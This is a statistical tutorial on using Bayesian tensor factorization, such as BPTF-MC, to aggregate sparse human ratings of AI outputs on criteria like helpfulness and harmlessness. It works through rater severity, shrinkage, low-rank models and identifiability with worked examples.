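# Aggregating Sparse Human Ratings of AI Outputs on Several Criteria with Bayesian Factorization

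## What is being estimated, and why are simple averages unreliable?

Companies and researchers ask people to rate the outputs of AI models, where an output is one model's response to one prompt. Developers use the ratings to train models to produce responses that people rate highly, and evaluators use them to compare models. Raters often score an output on several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Collecting ratings takes time and money, so each person usually rates only a few outputs, and most of the possible scores are missing.

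Bayesian factorization is a family of statistical methods for incomplete ratings of this kind. "Factorization" means the method describes each rater, output and criterion with a few numbers, infers those numbers from the existing scores, and combines them to predict the missing ones. "Bayesian" means each prediction is a range of plausible values with their probabilities, whereas simpler methods give one best guess. The most direct tests of the multi-criteria version used ratings of hotels and golf courses. There seems to be no published test of it on ratings of AI outputs, so the case for using it on them depends partly on what those ratings look like.

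### A table with mostly empty cells

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked 115 people to rate short stories. Members of an online writing forum wrote 100 of the stories, and five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 each. A website showed participants randomly chosen stories one at a time, without revealing who or what had written them. They scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including originality, fluency, surprise and overall creativity, and could stop whenever they liked.

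These scores form a rating tensor, a three-way table of raters, rated items and criteria in which most cells are empty. With 115 participants, 200 stories and 11 criteria, the table has 253,000 cells. The researchers collected 441 evaluations. If every evaluation covered all 11 criteria, that makes 4,851 scores, which fill just under 2% of the table. The average story received 2.2 evaluations, and the average participant rated fewer than four stories. A participant who never saw a story left all 11 of its cells empty, so we can't estimate their score on one criterion directly from their scores for that story on the others.

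A larger dataset called MultiPref is about as sparse. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from human preferences, reports that it has 10,461 pairs of responses and four annotations per pair, from a pool of 227 annotators. Four out of 227 is again a little under 2%. The criteria are helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, so MultiPref is closer to how developers talk about AI behaviour than a set of short stories is. But its annotators compared two responses instead of scoring each one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) codes those comparisons in five steps from −1 to 1, with zero for a tie.

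The criteria "helpful, honest and harmless" come from a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, who chose the words partly because they were "simple and memorable". In *Helpful, harmless, honest*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) point out that influential later work let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness as they saw fit. Two people who agree about a response may therefore give it different harmlessness scores because they define the word differently.

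Full tables exist, but they tend to be small or narrow. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had five people score eight AI-written texts on ten criteria about honesty and comprehensibility, and all 400 cells are filled. In DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, 123 raters each judged the same 350 conversations. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 25 ratings for each of 750 responses, but only of overall quality.

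*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that three to five ratings per item is the usual practice. Some datasets then discard some of these ratings. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five judgements per sample and kept the three that agreed most, which makes the raters look more consistent than they were.

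### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Let $y_{ijk}$ be the score that rater $i$ gives, or would give, to output $j$ on criterion $k$. Someone with a sparse table might want to know any of the following.

- One rater's missing score, $y_{ijk}$ itself. This is the natural target for a recommender system, which needs to guess what a particular customer will like.
- The score a population would give an output, $\theta_{jk}$. This is the average of $y_{ijk}$ over everyone whose view counts, including the many people who never saw the output.
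- The mean quality of an AI model, $\mu_{mk}$. This is the average of $\theta_{jk}$ over all the outputs that model $m$ would produce for some range of prompts.

Predicting one rater's missing score takes a fair amount of data from that rater. In its analysis of individual evaluators in MultiPref, *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* included only those with at least 50 annotations from an earlier period and 10 from a later one, which left 80 evaluators. Some error will remain however much data there is, because people don't always give the same thing the same score.

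A population score averages out that personal noise, but it requires deciding who belongs to the population. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, 91% of participants were native Italian speakers, so a plain average of their scores mostly describes Italian readers. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 AI models in conversation, then weighted the results to match census data. The choice of population can change a model's rank. Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

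The study by Popp and colleagues shows how far an output's score can lie from its model's mean. GPT-4 had the highest average of the four models tested, 3.94 out of 5, against 2.89 for the runner-up. But the highest-scoring text, at 4.22, came from Luminous Base, whose other text scored 1.40. Someone choosing a text to publish would therefore pick one by Luminous Base, while someone choosing a model to deploy would pick GPT-4. The model averages are also unreliable, because the researchers selected one of the best and one of the worst of 20 texts from each model, and the average of those two may differ from the average of all 20. The researchers themselves consider the study, which had five raters, too small for meaningful comparisons between models.

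### How an average can reverse the order of two outputs

Suppose two raters, P and Q, score three outputs on a single criterion. Each of them sees only two of the outputs.

| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater P | 3 | | 2 |
| Rater Q | | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The averages put B above A. But no one rated both A and B, so the comparison mixes a difference between outputs with a difference between raters. Output C is the only place where the two raters meet, and there Q scored two points higher than P. If Q is simply more generous by two points, then Q's 4 for B is worth a 2 on P's scale, and A comes out ahead by 3 to 2. In one line:

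$$A - B = (3 - 4) - (2 - 4) = +1$$

The technical name for what has just been removed is severity, a rater's tendency to score lower than other raters for the same quality.

The corrected order may also be wrong, because it rests on a single shared output. Q may be no more generous than P in general and may just have liked C. If Q had given C a 3, the correction would have been one point and A and B would have tied. The correction also adds noise because it uses four scores instead of two, which doubles the variance of the comparison if the random errors in the scores are independent and have equal variance. A better method would correct for the raters only as far as the evidence supports and keep track of the remaining uncertainty.

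### The Bayesian vocabulary, on one unknown number

Let $d$ be how many points higher Q would score than P, on average, for the same quality. It is the only unknown needed for the correction.

The prior is a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of $d$ is before anyone looks at the scores. Suppose raters' severity has a standard deviation of one point. The gap in severity between two randomly chosen raters then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 (1 from each rater), so a gap of one point would be ordinary and a gap of four would be surprising.

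The likelihood is the probability of the observed scores for each possible value of $d$. Suppose a rater's individual scores vary around that rater's usual level, also with a standard deviation of one point. The observed gap of 2 on output C is the difference between two such scores, so it also has a variance of 2 around the true gap. An observed gap of 2 is most probable if $d$ is 2, but it is not very surprising if $d$ is 1 or even 0.

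Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior: the distribution of the unknown quantity given the ratings and the prior assumptions. When both ingredients are bell curves and the prior is centred on zero, the posterior mean has a simple form:

$$\text{estimate of } d = \frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{prior variance} + \text{noise variance}} \times \text{observed gap} = \frac{2}{2+2} \times 2 = 1$$

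The estimate has moved halfway from the observed 2 towards zero. This pull towards the prior mean is called shrinkage, and it is stronger when the data are few or noisy. The posterior standard deviation is one point, so a 95% credible interval for $d$ runs from about −1 to 3. A 95% credible interval contains the unknown value with 95% probability, if the assumptions hold.

A one-point correction for severity makes A and B equal, but other assumptions about severity give different results. In the table below, we keep the random noise in ratings at one point, assume no prior knowledge about the outputs, and vary only how much raters differ in severity.

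| Spread of severity among raters (standard deviation) | Estimated gap between Q and P | Estimate of A minus B | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.6 | +0.6 | 62% |
| Unlimited | 2 | +1 | 69% |

The top row is the simple average, which assumes that all raters are equally severe. The bottom row is the full two-point correction, which assumes that, before seeing the scores, a gap of any size between raters is equally plausible. A overtakes B when raters differ by more than a single rater's scores vary. Even with the full correction, there is about a 30% chance that B is the better output. I would not conclude that either output is better, and I would not expect four scores to settle it.

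Published evaluations already report the uncertainty in their rankings. Petrova and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Pro a 95.6% posterior probability of being the best of the 28 models they evaluated. The credible intervals of many lower-ranked models overlap so much that the order of those models means little.

### What two or three ratings can support

Shrinkage applies to an output's average score as well as to the gap between two raters, and there it has a close relative in the older theory of measurement. Let $\rho_1$ be the expected correlation between two ratings of the same item by different raters. The reliability of an average of $k$ ratings then follows from the Spearman-Brown formula, which *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) recommends for planning how many ratings to collect:

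$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative drawing, reports a $\rho_1$ of 0.39 for the creativity of 11,075 drawings rated by a pool of 50 people. At the median of eight ratings per drawing, the average has a reliability of 0.84. The same formula gives 0.56 for two ratings and 0.66 for three, and at least five are needed to exceed 0.75. Raters may agree more or less about text than about drawings, so these figures are only a guide.

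In the simplest Bayesian model, with normal distributions and known variances, the reliability $\rho_k$ is exactly the fraction of an output's distance from the overall mean that remains after shrinkage. If an output's two ratings average 1.5 points above the mean and the reliability is 0.56, the best estimate of its true lead is about 0.8 points. The rest is probably due to which raters it happened to get. This matters most at the top of a ranking, because a disproportionate number of the outputs with the highest averages had generous raters.

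Sparse averages also often rank outputs in the wrong order. Suppose one output is truly half a point better than another, different people rate each of them, and single ratings scatter around the population's score with a standard deviation of one point. With two ratings per output, the worse output gets the higher average about 31% of the time. This falls to 27% with three ratings and 4% with 25, the number used in *Artificial Hivemind*.

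A model's mean quality can be estimated much more reliably than the quality of a single output, because errors on single outputs partly cancel when averaged over many of them. In the short-story data, the average creativity score was 3.27 for the AI-written stories and 3.16 for the human ones, each with a standard error of 0.09, although a typical story had two ratings. Such standard errors can still be too small because the errors are not independent. A generous rater who scores several stories raises the scores of all of them.

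Pandita and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring which rater gave each score. They simulated comparisons between two AI models by resampling real ratings and deliberately making one model slightly worse. With 5,000 ratings from the DICES data, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when the simulation ignored rater identity. It rose to 0.045, close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, when the simulation kept track of raters across conversations.

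Correcting for differences between raters requires raters to have scored some of the same items, and in sparse data they rarely have. If the website had assigned the 200 stories at random, two participants would have had about 0.07 stories in common on average, so most pairs would have shared none. Two people with no story in common can be compared only through others. For example, P may share a story with R, who shares a different one with Q, but each link adds noise. Some datasets have no links at all. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) mentions open datasets in which each annotator rates a unique subset of responses. If one annotator in such a dataset were a point more generous and every response they saw were a point worse, the scores would be the same, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the rater was generous or the responses were good. Overlap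 is also no use where the publisher has removed the rater identifiers, as Pandita and colleagues say is common, because nobody can tell which scores came from the same person.

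## How can a low-rank model predict ratings that nobody gave?

The severity correction for raters P and Q used one number per rater, which can describe how generous a rater is but not what kind of answer they prefer. One person may prefer long, careful answers and another short ones. To represent these differences in taste, a low-rank model, the kind that factorization produces, uses several numbers for each rater and each output.

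### Matrix factorization for one criterion

With only one criterion, the scores form a two-way table, or matrix, with a row for each rater and a column for each output. The standard way to fill in such a table comes from recommender systems. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the method, variants of which made up most of their winning entries in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. The predicted score of rater $i$ for output $j$ is

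$$\hat{y}_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_{ir}\,v_{jr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the scores. The rater term $a_i$ is how far above that mean rater $i$ tends to score, which is severity with the sign reversed. The output term $b_j$ is how far above the mean output $j$'s scores tend to be. The last part is an inner product, which multiplies each of the rater's latent factors $u_{ir}$ by the output's matching factor $v_{jr}$ and adds up the results. The number of factors, $R$, is the rank.

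Koren and colleagues illustrate the additive terms with a critical viewer called Joe. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more, and Joe tends to give 0.3 less, then Joe's estimated rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. These terms alone would put all films in the same order for every viewer. With the inner product, the model can predict that Joe prefers one film to another even if most people prefer the other.

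A low-rank model can predict missing scores because it assumes that all raters' scores are built from a few shared patterns. Suppose that, after subtracting the additive terms, rater P's scores are +0.5 for output A, −1 for B and +0.5 for C. Rater Q's are +1 for A and −2 for B, and Q never saw C. In a rank-1 model, every rater's scores are a multiple of one shared pattern. Q's scores for A and B are twice P's, so the model predicts +1 for C. In a rank-2 model, each rater's scores are a mixture of two patterns, in proportions that differ between raters, so the model needs more scores from each rater to estimate the proportions.

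### Fitting the factors

Nobody supplies the factors in advance. A computer searches for the values that minimize

$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{scored}} \left(y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda\left[\sum_i \left(a_i^2+\lVert u_i\rVert^2\right)+\sum_j \left(b_j^2+\lVert v_j\rVert^2\right)\right]$$

The first sum is the squared error over the scores that exist. The rest is a penalty on large values, where $\lVert u_i\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of rater $i$'s factors. Adding such a penalty is called regularization, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation: they hide some scores, fit the model to the others, and keep the value that gives the best predictions of the hidden scores.

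The penalty is essential because the data are sparse. In the short-story study, the average participant rated fewer than four stories. A rank-3 model has four unknowns per rater (three factors and the additive term), so without the penalty it could often overfit, matching all of a participant's scores on one criterion exactly, including random noise, and predicting the missing ones badly. The penalty reduces overfitting by shrinking the estimates towards zero. If the other terms are fixed and a rater has $n$ scores, the rater term keeps a fraction $n/(n+\lambda)$ of the average deviation in those scores.

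Empty cells contribute nothing to the objective, but *Scalable Tucker Factorization for Sparse Tensors* (2017) points out that several programs for large tables predict missing entries as zeros. With 98% of the cells empty, such a program would predict scores close to zero for nearly every cell, even on a 1-to-5 scale.

There are two common ways to find the minimum. Stochastic gradient descent goes through the scores one at a time. It computes the prediction error $e$ for a score and then adjusts the factors involved:

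$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \gamma\,(e\,v_j - \lambda u_i), \qquad v_j \leftarrow v_j + \gamma\,(e\,u_i - \lambda v_j)$$

The step size $\gamma$ is a small number. If a rank-1 model has $u = v = 1$, it predicts a deviation of 1. If the true deviation is 2, the error is 1. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.1, each factor rises to 1.09 and the prediction to about 1.19. Many passes through the data bring the predictions close to the scores. This version, which Koren and colleagues give, applies the penalty fifty times for a rater with fifty scores, so the pull towards zero doesn't weaken as a rater's data accumulate. The objective above penalizes each factor only once, so people with many scores can depart further from the average.

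Alternating least squares holds all the output values fixed and solves for the rater values. With the outputs fixed, finding one rater's factors is an ordinary linear regression with a penalty, and it has an exact solution. The algorithm then fixes the raters, solves for the outputs, and repeats. No step can make the objective worse, but the place where it stops may not be the best one, and it can depend heavily on the starting values. Running the algorithm from several starting points is a cheap check. (The sampling algorithm in the next section takes turns in a similar way, but draws values at random instead of solving for the best ones.)

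### CP factorization for several criteria

To handle several criteria at once, CP factorization gives each criterion a list of factors too. The prediction for rater $i$, output $j$ and criterion $k$ is

$$\hat{y}_{ijk} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_{ir}\,v_{jr}\,m_{kr}$$

The objective is the same as before, plus a penalty on the criterion factors $m_{kr}$, and alternating least squares now cycles through three sets of factors instead of two. Morise, Oyama and Kurihara (2019), in *Bayesian probabilistic tensor factorization for recommendation and rating aggregation*, build on this formula in BPTF-MC, a Bayesian model they tested on hotels and golf courses. Their formula has no mean or additive terms, which has consequences discussed below.

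CP stands for CANDECOMP/PARAFAC, short for "canonical decomposition" and "parallel factors". Kolda and Bader (2008), in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, trace both names to 1970, when two groups independently proposed the same method. One group, Carroll and Chang, wanted an alternative to averaging over people, because averaging erased their different points of view. Morise and colleagues mistakenly expand CP as "conditional probability", but they give the correct name in brackets beside it. Their formula is correct and involves no probabilities.

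Here is a hand calculation of one cell at rank 2, for an AI response to a medical question. All the values are invented.

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater P | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rater Q | 1 | −1 |
| The response | 3.5 | 1 |
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.8 |
| Harmlessness | 1 | −0.6 |

For P's score on helpfulness, multiply down each column and add:

$$(1 \times 3.5 \times 1) + (0.5 \times 1 \times 0.8) = 3.5 + 0.4 = 3.9$$

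The same arithmetic gives 3.2 for P on harmlessness, 2.7 for Q on helpfulness and 4.1 for Q on harmlessness. Factor 1 contributes 3.5 to all four predicted ratings, and factor 2 describes how the two people differ. P's predicted rating is higher for helpfulness than for harmlessness, while Q's is higher for harmlessness.

Suppose Q never scored this response. The model can still predict Q's rating because it can estimate Q's factors from Q's scores for other responses, the response's factors from other people's scores for it, and the criterion factors from everyone's scores.

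The prediction relies on a strong assumption that, for each factor, the pattern of which raters favour which outputs is the same on every criterion, and only its strength and sign change. In the example, factor 2 has a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on harmlessness for every rater and every output.

Low-rank models are already used in AI evaluation. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) fits a tensor factorization to ratings from people and AI raters, and *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) infers a low-rank table of scores from pairwise comparisons. Neither paper tests BPTF-MC on people's ratings of AI outputs.

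### Why not fit each criterion separately?

With 500 raters, 1,000 outputs and 3 criteria, the full table has 1.5 million cells. A rank-3 CP model describes it with 3 × (500 + 1,000 + 3) = 4,509 factor values. In general, as *Linked-Tucker Factorized Individualized Regression for Paired Multivariate Categorical Outcomes* (2026) explains, a low-rank CP model reduces the number of values from the product of the table's dimensions to the rank times their sum.

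The same data can also be arranged as a separate matrix for each criterion, or as a single matrix with 500 rows and 3,000 columns, one column for each combination of output and criterion. The table below compares these options, leaving out additive terms. It assumes that three people rate each output on every criterion, for 9,000 scores in all.

| Model | Factor values | Scores per factor value |
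|---|---|---|
| Three separate matrices, rank 3 | 13,500 | 0.7 |
| One long matrix, rank 3 | 10,500 | 0.9 |
| CP, rank 3 | 4,509 | 2.0 |
| Tucker, 3 factors of each kind | 4,536 | 2.0 |

Both matrix arrangements have more unknowns than scores, so they depend heavily on the penalty. They also waste information. With separate matrices, ten harmlessness scores for a response don't help predict its helpfulness. The long matrix uses all of a person's scores to estimate their factors, but it treats the helpfulness and harmlessness of one response as if they belonged to two unrelated responses. CP uses every score to estimate the factors of its rater, response and criterion.

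In the short-story data, the average participant gave about 42 scores if every evaluation covered all 11 criteria, which is plenty for estimating three factors. But those scores covered fewer than four stories, so they are less informative than 42 scores on different stories would be, because someone who was in a bad mood when reading one story may have marked it down on all 11 criteria.

Tucker factorization, the last row of the table, relaxes CP's assumption by adding a small extra table called a core tensor, with entries $g_{pqs}$:

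$$\hat{y}_{ijk} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sum_{s} g_{pqs}\,u_{ip}\,v_{jq}\,m_{ks}$$

In CP, a rater's first factor combines only with the first factor of the output and the first factor of the criterion. In Tucker, any rater factor can combine with any output factor and any criterion factor, and the core contains the weight of each combination. CP is the special case in which every core entry is zero unless $p$, $q$ and $s$ are equal. Tucker also allows a different number of factors for each dimension. This may suit AI ratings, where there are many raters with varied tastes and only a handful of criteria. Five factors for raters, five for outputs and two for criteria would take 7,556 values, including 50 in the core. With two or three ratings per output, though, I would start with CP and add a core only if it improved predictions of hidden scores.

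### When the predictions fail

If two groups share no raters or responses, the scores can't determine how one group's raters would score the other group's responses. Suppose English-speaking raters score only English responses and Japanese-speaking raters score only Japanese ones. In a rank-1 model, you could double the factors of all the English-speaking raters and halve those of all the English responses. Every prediction within the English group would stay the same, but the predictions of how English-speaking raters would score Japanese responses would double. Both sets of predictions fit the scores equally well. The penalty will favour one of them, but that isn't evidence about the raters.

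A single bilingual rater may not be enough to link two such groups. In a matrix model without additive terms, the link requires at least as many shared raters or outputs as there are factors, each with several scores in both groups.

An output with no scores is an extreme case, which recommender researchers call the cold start problem. The penalty sets the output's factors to zero, so a model with additive terms predicts the overall mean plus the rater's usual deviation. A penalized CP model without additive terms predicts zero, which is outside a 1-to-5 scale. The problem is probably worse for AI outputs than for hotels, because a hotel collects reviews for years. A new version of an AI model produces responses that nobody has rated, and a factorization based only on scores can't distinguish between those responses.

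A low-rank model can mispredict a criterion whose scores follow their own pattern. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness scores follow shared tastes, but honesty scores depend mainly on whether the rater checked the facts. If the rank is too low, the model fits the patterns that reduce total error most, and its honesty predictions are distorted copies of the others. Adding a factor that affects only honesty solves this, but the model then has to estimate that factor from the honesty scores alone, just as it would if honesty had a separate matrix.

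If a model's rank (its number of factors) is too high, it can reproduce every existing score and still predict the missing ones badly. There is no simple rule for choosing the rank. Kolda and Bader mention a 9 × 9 × 9 table whose exact rank mathematicians had only narrowed down to between 18 and 23. With noisy data, you can't identify the right rank from a close fit, so the practical approach is to try several ranks and compare how well they predict scores hidden from the model.

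When a rater never saw a response, all of their scores for it are missing. A fair test of the model's predictions for this case therefore hides whole evaluations, meaning all of a rater's scores for a response. If the researcher instead hides individual scores at random, the model can often predict a rater's hidden helpfulness score from their harmlessness score for the same response.

**Scores may be missing for a reason.** Raters may skip the honesty question when they can't check a claim, which would leave honesty scores mostly for easy cases. A model fitted to those scores may be wrong about the hard cases, and testing it on hidden easy scores won't reveal the error. In *Marformer*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) face the same issue with a neural network that predicts missing values, such as one judge's rating of one document on one criterion, without assuming low rank. They train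 it by hiding known values, and justify this for data missing completely at random, meaning that whether a value is missing is unrelated to any of the values. They call this an unverified assumption for the real ratings they used. The network outperformed the methods they compared it with on those ratings at the largest training size, so a low-rank model is not the only candidate.

### The cost of leaving out the additive terms

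In a plain additive model, each score is the sum of a rater effect, an output effect and a criterion effect. CP needs three factors to reproduce this model exactly, one for each effect. A rank-3 CP model without additive terms could therefore use all its factors on severity, average quality and the average level of each criterion, leaving none for differences in taste.

At rank 2 something stranger happens. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the three effects for a cell, and let $\alpha$ be a large number. Then

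$$a + b + c \;\approx\; \alpha\left(1+\frac{a}{\alpha}\right)\left(1+\frac{b}{\alpha}\right)\left(1+\frac{c}{\alpha}\right) - \alpha$$

The right-hand side is a CP model with only two factors. If the effects are −0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, their sum is 0.4. With $\alpha = 100$, the two factors contribute about 100.399 and −100, which add up to 0.399. A larger $\alpha$ gives a closer fit, so there is no best rank-2 model. The fit can always be improved by using larger values that almost cancel. Kolda and Bader call this degeneracy, and their standard example has the same algebraic form as the additive model. *Fifty Shades of Ratings* (2016), a paper on film recommendations, prefers Tucker partly because fitting CP is "ill-posed in general".

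The penalty keeps the values from growing without limit. Still, it seems better to include the additive terms, or at least to subtract the means first, so that the factors describe only what is left.

### What the factors mean

Fitted factors sometimes seem to have meanings that people can name. In the Netflix data, Koren and colleagues found a factor with lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other. A developer might similarly hope to find a "cautious" factor or a "likes detail" factor.

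In a matrix model, the scores don't determine such axes. Suppose a rater has factors (1, 1) and an output has (2, 0), so their inner product is 2. Rotating both clockwise by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 0) for the rater and (1.41, −1.41) for the output, and the inner product is still 2. Applying the same rotation to every rater and output leaves every prediction unchanged. The penalty also stays the same, because rotation doesn't affect the length of a list of factors. Yet a rater who seemed to care equally about two things now seems to care about only one. Analysts can choose one version by convention, such as requiring perpendicular factors in order of importance, but people's tastes need not follow that convention.

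CP is more rigid. Each criterion applies its own weights to the factors, and a rotation that preserves the predictions for helpfulness will usually spoil those for harmlessness. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) attributes this rigidity to the links between the slices of the table, which here are the criteria. The best-known guarantee is a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. Let $k_U$ be the largest number such that any $k_U$ columns of the table of rater factors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Define $k_V$ and $k_M$ in the same way for outputs and criteria. The factors are unique, up to order and scale, if

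$$k_U + k_V + k_M \geq 2R + 2$$

With hundreds of raters and outputs, $k_U$ and $k_V$ will normally both equal $R$. The condition then reduces to $k_M \geq 2$, meaning that no two factors weight the criteria in the same proportions. In the medical example, the weights are 1 and 1 for factor 1, and 0.8 and −0.6 for factor 2, so the condition holds. If both factors raised helpfulness and harmlessness equally, the condition would fail and the two factors could be rotated, as in matrix factorization.

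This could realistically happen with AI ratings because of the halo effect, the tendency of an overall impression, or of one prominent criterion, to pull a rater's other scores towards it. If the halo effect makes all the criteria move together, the factors will have nearly proportional weights, and small errors in the scores can change the factors a lot. Kruskal's theorem also assumes an exact, complete table, so it doesn't guarantee stable factors when 98% of the cells are empty and the rest are noisy.

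Even when the factors are otherwise unique, their order and scale are arbitrary. Doubling all the rater values on one factor and halving all the output values on it leaves the predicted ratings unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both. A rater value of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself. Tucker factors are even less determined, because a change to the core can offset any invertible linear transformation of them.

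None of these changes affects the predicted scores, so the scores are safer to interpret than the factors, provided that the raters and outputs are well connected. *Multilayer tensor factorization with applications to recommender systems* (2017) also treats accurate prediction as the main goal and interpreting the factors directly as less important. To find out whether raters judge honesty differently from helpfulness, it is better to compare the predicted scores on those criteria than their factors.

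## What does the Bayesian version add, and how is it computed?

A penalized low-rank fit makes predictions that look equally definite whether a rater has given four scores or four hundred. The Bayesian version combines the factors with the same formula, but it treats them as uncertain and carries that uncertainty into the predictions.

### The penalty is a prior

The penalty on large factors may look like a practical trick to prevent overfitting, but it follows from assumptions about probability. Suppose each score equals the CP prediction plus normally distributed noise, and each factor has a normal prior centred on zero. It is easiest to work with precision, which is one divided by the variance. Let the noise have precision $\alpha$ and the prior have precision $\tau$. The logarithm of the posterior density is then

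$$-\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{\text{scored}}\left(y_{ijk}-\hat{y}_{ijk}\right)^2-\frac{\tau}{2}\left[\sum_i\lVert u_i\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert v_j\rVert^2+\sum_k\lVert m_k\rVert^2\right]+\text{constant}$$

Multiplying by $-2/\alpha$ turns this into the penalized squared error from the previous section, with $\lambda = \tau/\alpha$. The factors that minimize the penalized error therefore have the highest posterior density, and are called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Mnih and Salakhutdinov, 2007) introduced a model of this kind for a two-way table and applied it to the Netflix film ratings.

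In the Bayesian version, the penalty strength $\lambda$ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, so it should be large when scores are noisy or when people differ little. Gradient descent that applies the penalty once per score corresponds to a prior that becomes tighter the more a person rates, which is an odd assumption.

The peak of a posterior, the MAP estimate, can be a poor summary of it. For example, suppose a rank-1 model has one rater and one output, with a single score 0.5 above the mean. The predicted deviation from the mean is $u \times v$, both factors have prior precision 1, and the noise precision is 2. The MAP estimate sets both factors to zero, so it predicts no deviation. In this model, it shrinks larger deviations by 0.5 and smaller ones to zero. Averaging $u \times v$ over the whole posterior instead predicts a deviation of about 0.19. The density is highest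 where both factors are zero, but most of the probability lies elsewhere, and the above-average score makes factors with the same sign more probable than factors with opposite signs.

### From film ratings to several criteria

The MAP estimate still depends on someone choosing the penalty. Cross-validation needs at least one fit for each candidate value, which takes a long time when a single fit is slow. A 60-factor model of the Netflix data, for example, has about 30 million parameters. Treating $\tau$ as another unknown and maximizing over everything at once can fail badly. If every factor is zero, raising $\tau$ increases the prior density without limit, so maximizing may lead to a fit that predicts nothing.

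Salakhutdinov and Mnih (2008), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Matrix Factorization using Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, averaged over the unknowns instead of maximizing over them. They also put a prior (a hyperprior) on the prior's mean and precision (its hyperparameters), so the data determine how strongly the model shrinks each rater's factors and what it shrinks them towards.

Two years later, *Temporal Collaborative Filtering with Bayesian Probabilistic Tensor Factorization* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2010) added time as a third dimension, motivated by a problem in predicting sales. The model centred the prior for each period's factors on the previous period's factors, so that patterns could change gradually but not abruptly. It also estimated the noise precision.

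Morise and colleagues made BPTF-MC by replacing time with criteria. Criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness have no natural order, so the team dropped the link between neighbouring periods and gave the criteria the same kind of prior as raters and items. They fixed the noise precision at 2, as Salakhutdinov and Mnih had done.

### BPTF-MC in full

The model has three layers. The lowest is the likelihood, which describes how a score arises from the factors:

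$$y_{ijk} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{R} u_{ir}v_{jr}m_{kr},\; \alpha^{-1}\right)$$

The symbol $\mathcal{N}$ means a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. Only cells with scores enter the likelihood.

Above it are the priors on the factors. Each rater, output and criterion has a list of $R$ factors, and each list comes from a multivariate normal distribution:

$$u_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_U,\Lambda_U^{-1}), \qquad v_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_V,\Lambda_V^{-1}), \qquad m_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_M,\Lambda_M^{-1})$$

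Here $\mu_U$ is the average of the raters' factor lists. $\Lambda_U$ is a precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, and describes how much raters vary on each factor and how the factors vary together.

At the top are the hyperpriors. For the raters they are

$$\Lambda_U \sim \mathcal{W}(W_0,\nu_0), \qquad \mu_U \mid \Lambda_U \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_0,(\beta_0\Lambda_U)^{-1}\right)$$

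and the outputs and criteria have hyperpriors of the same form. $\mathcal{W}$ is the Wishart distribution, which is a distribution over precision matrices. Its mean is $\nu_0 W_0$, and a larger $\nu_0$ makes it more concentrated. The number $\beta_0$ says how many raters' worth of evidence the prior mean $\mu_0$ counts for. Together these two distributions form a Normal-Wishart prior.

Morise and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$, $\mu_0 = 0$, $\nu_0 = R$ and $W_0$ to the identity matrix. They don't report the rank, the number of draws, how many early draws they discarded, or $\beta_0$, so nobody could repeat their experiment exactly from the paper.

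The upper layers fix one of the problems from the previous section, predicting zero for an output that nobody has scored. In BPTF-MC the prior pulls such an output's factors towards $\mu_V$, the average output, and the model learns $\mu_V$ from all the other scores. For a new output, the model then predicts roughly the score that a given rater would give a typical output on a given criterion. The model still can't distinguish between two unrated outputs.

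To predict a missing score $y^*_{ijk}$, the model averages over everything it doesn't know:

$$p(y^*_{ijk}\mid Y) = \int p(y^*_{ijk}\mid u_i,v_j,m_k)\; p(U,V,M,\Theta\mid Y)\; dU\,dV\,dM\,d\Theta$$

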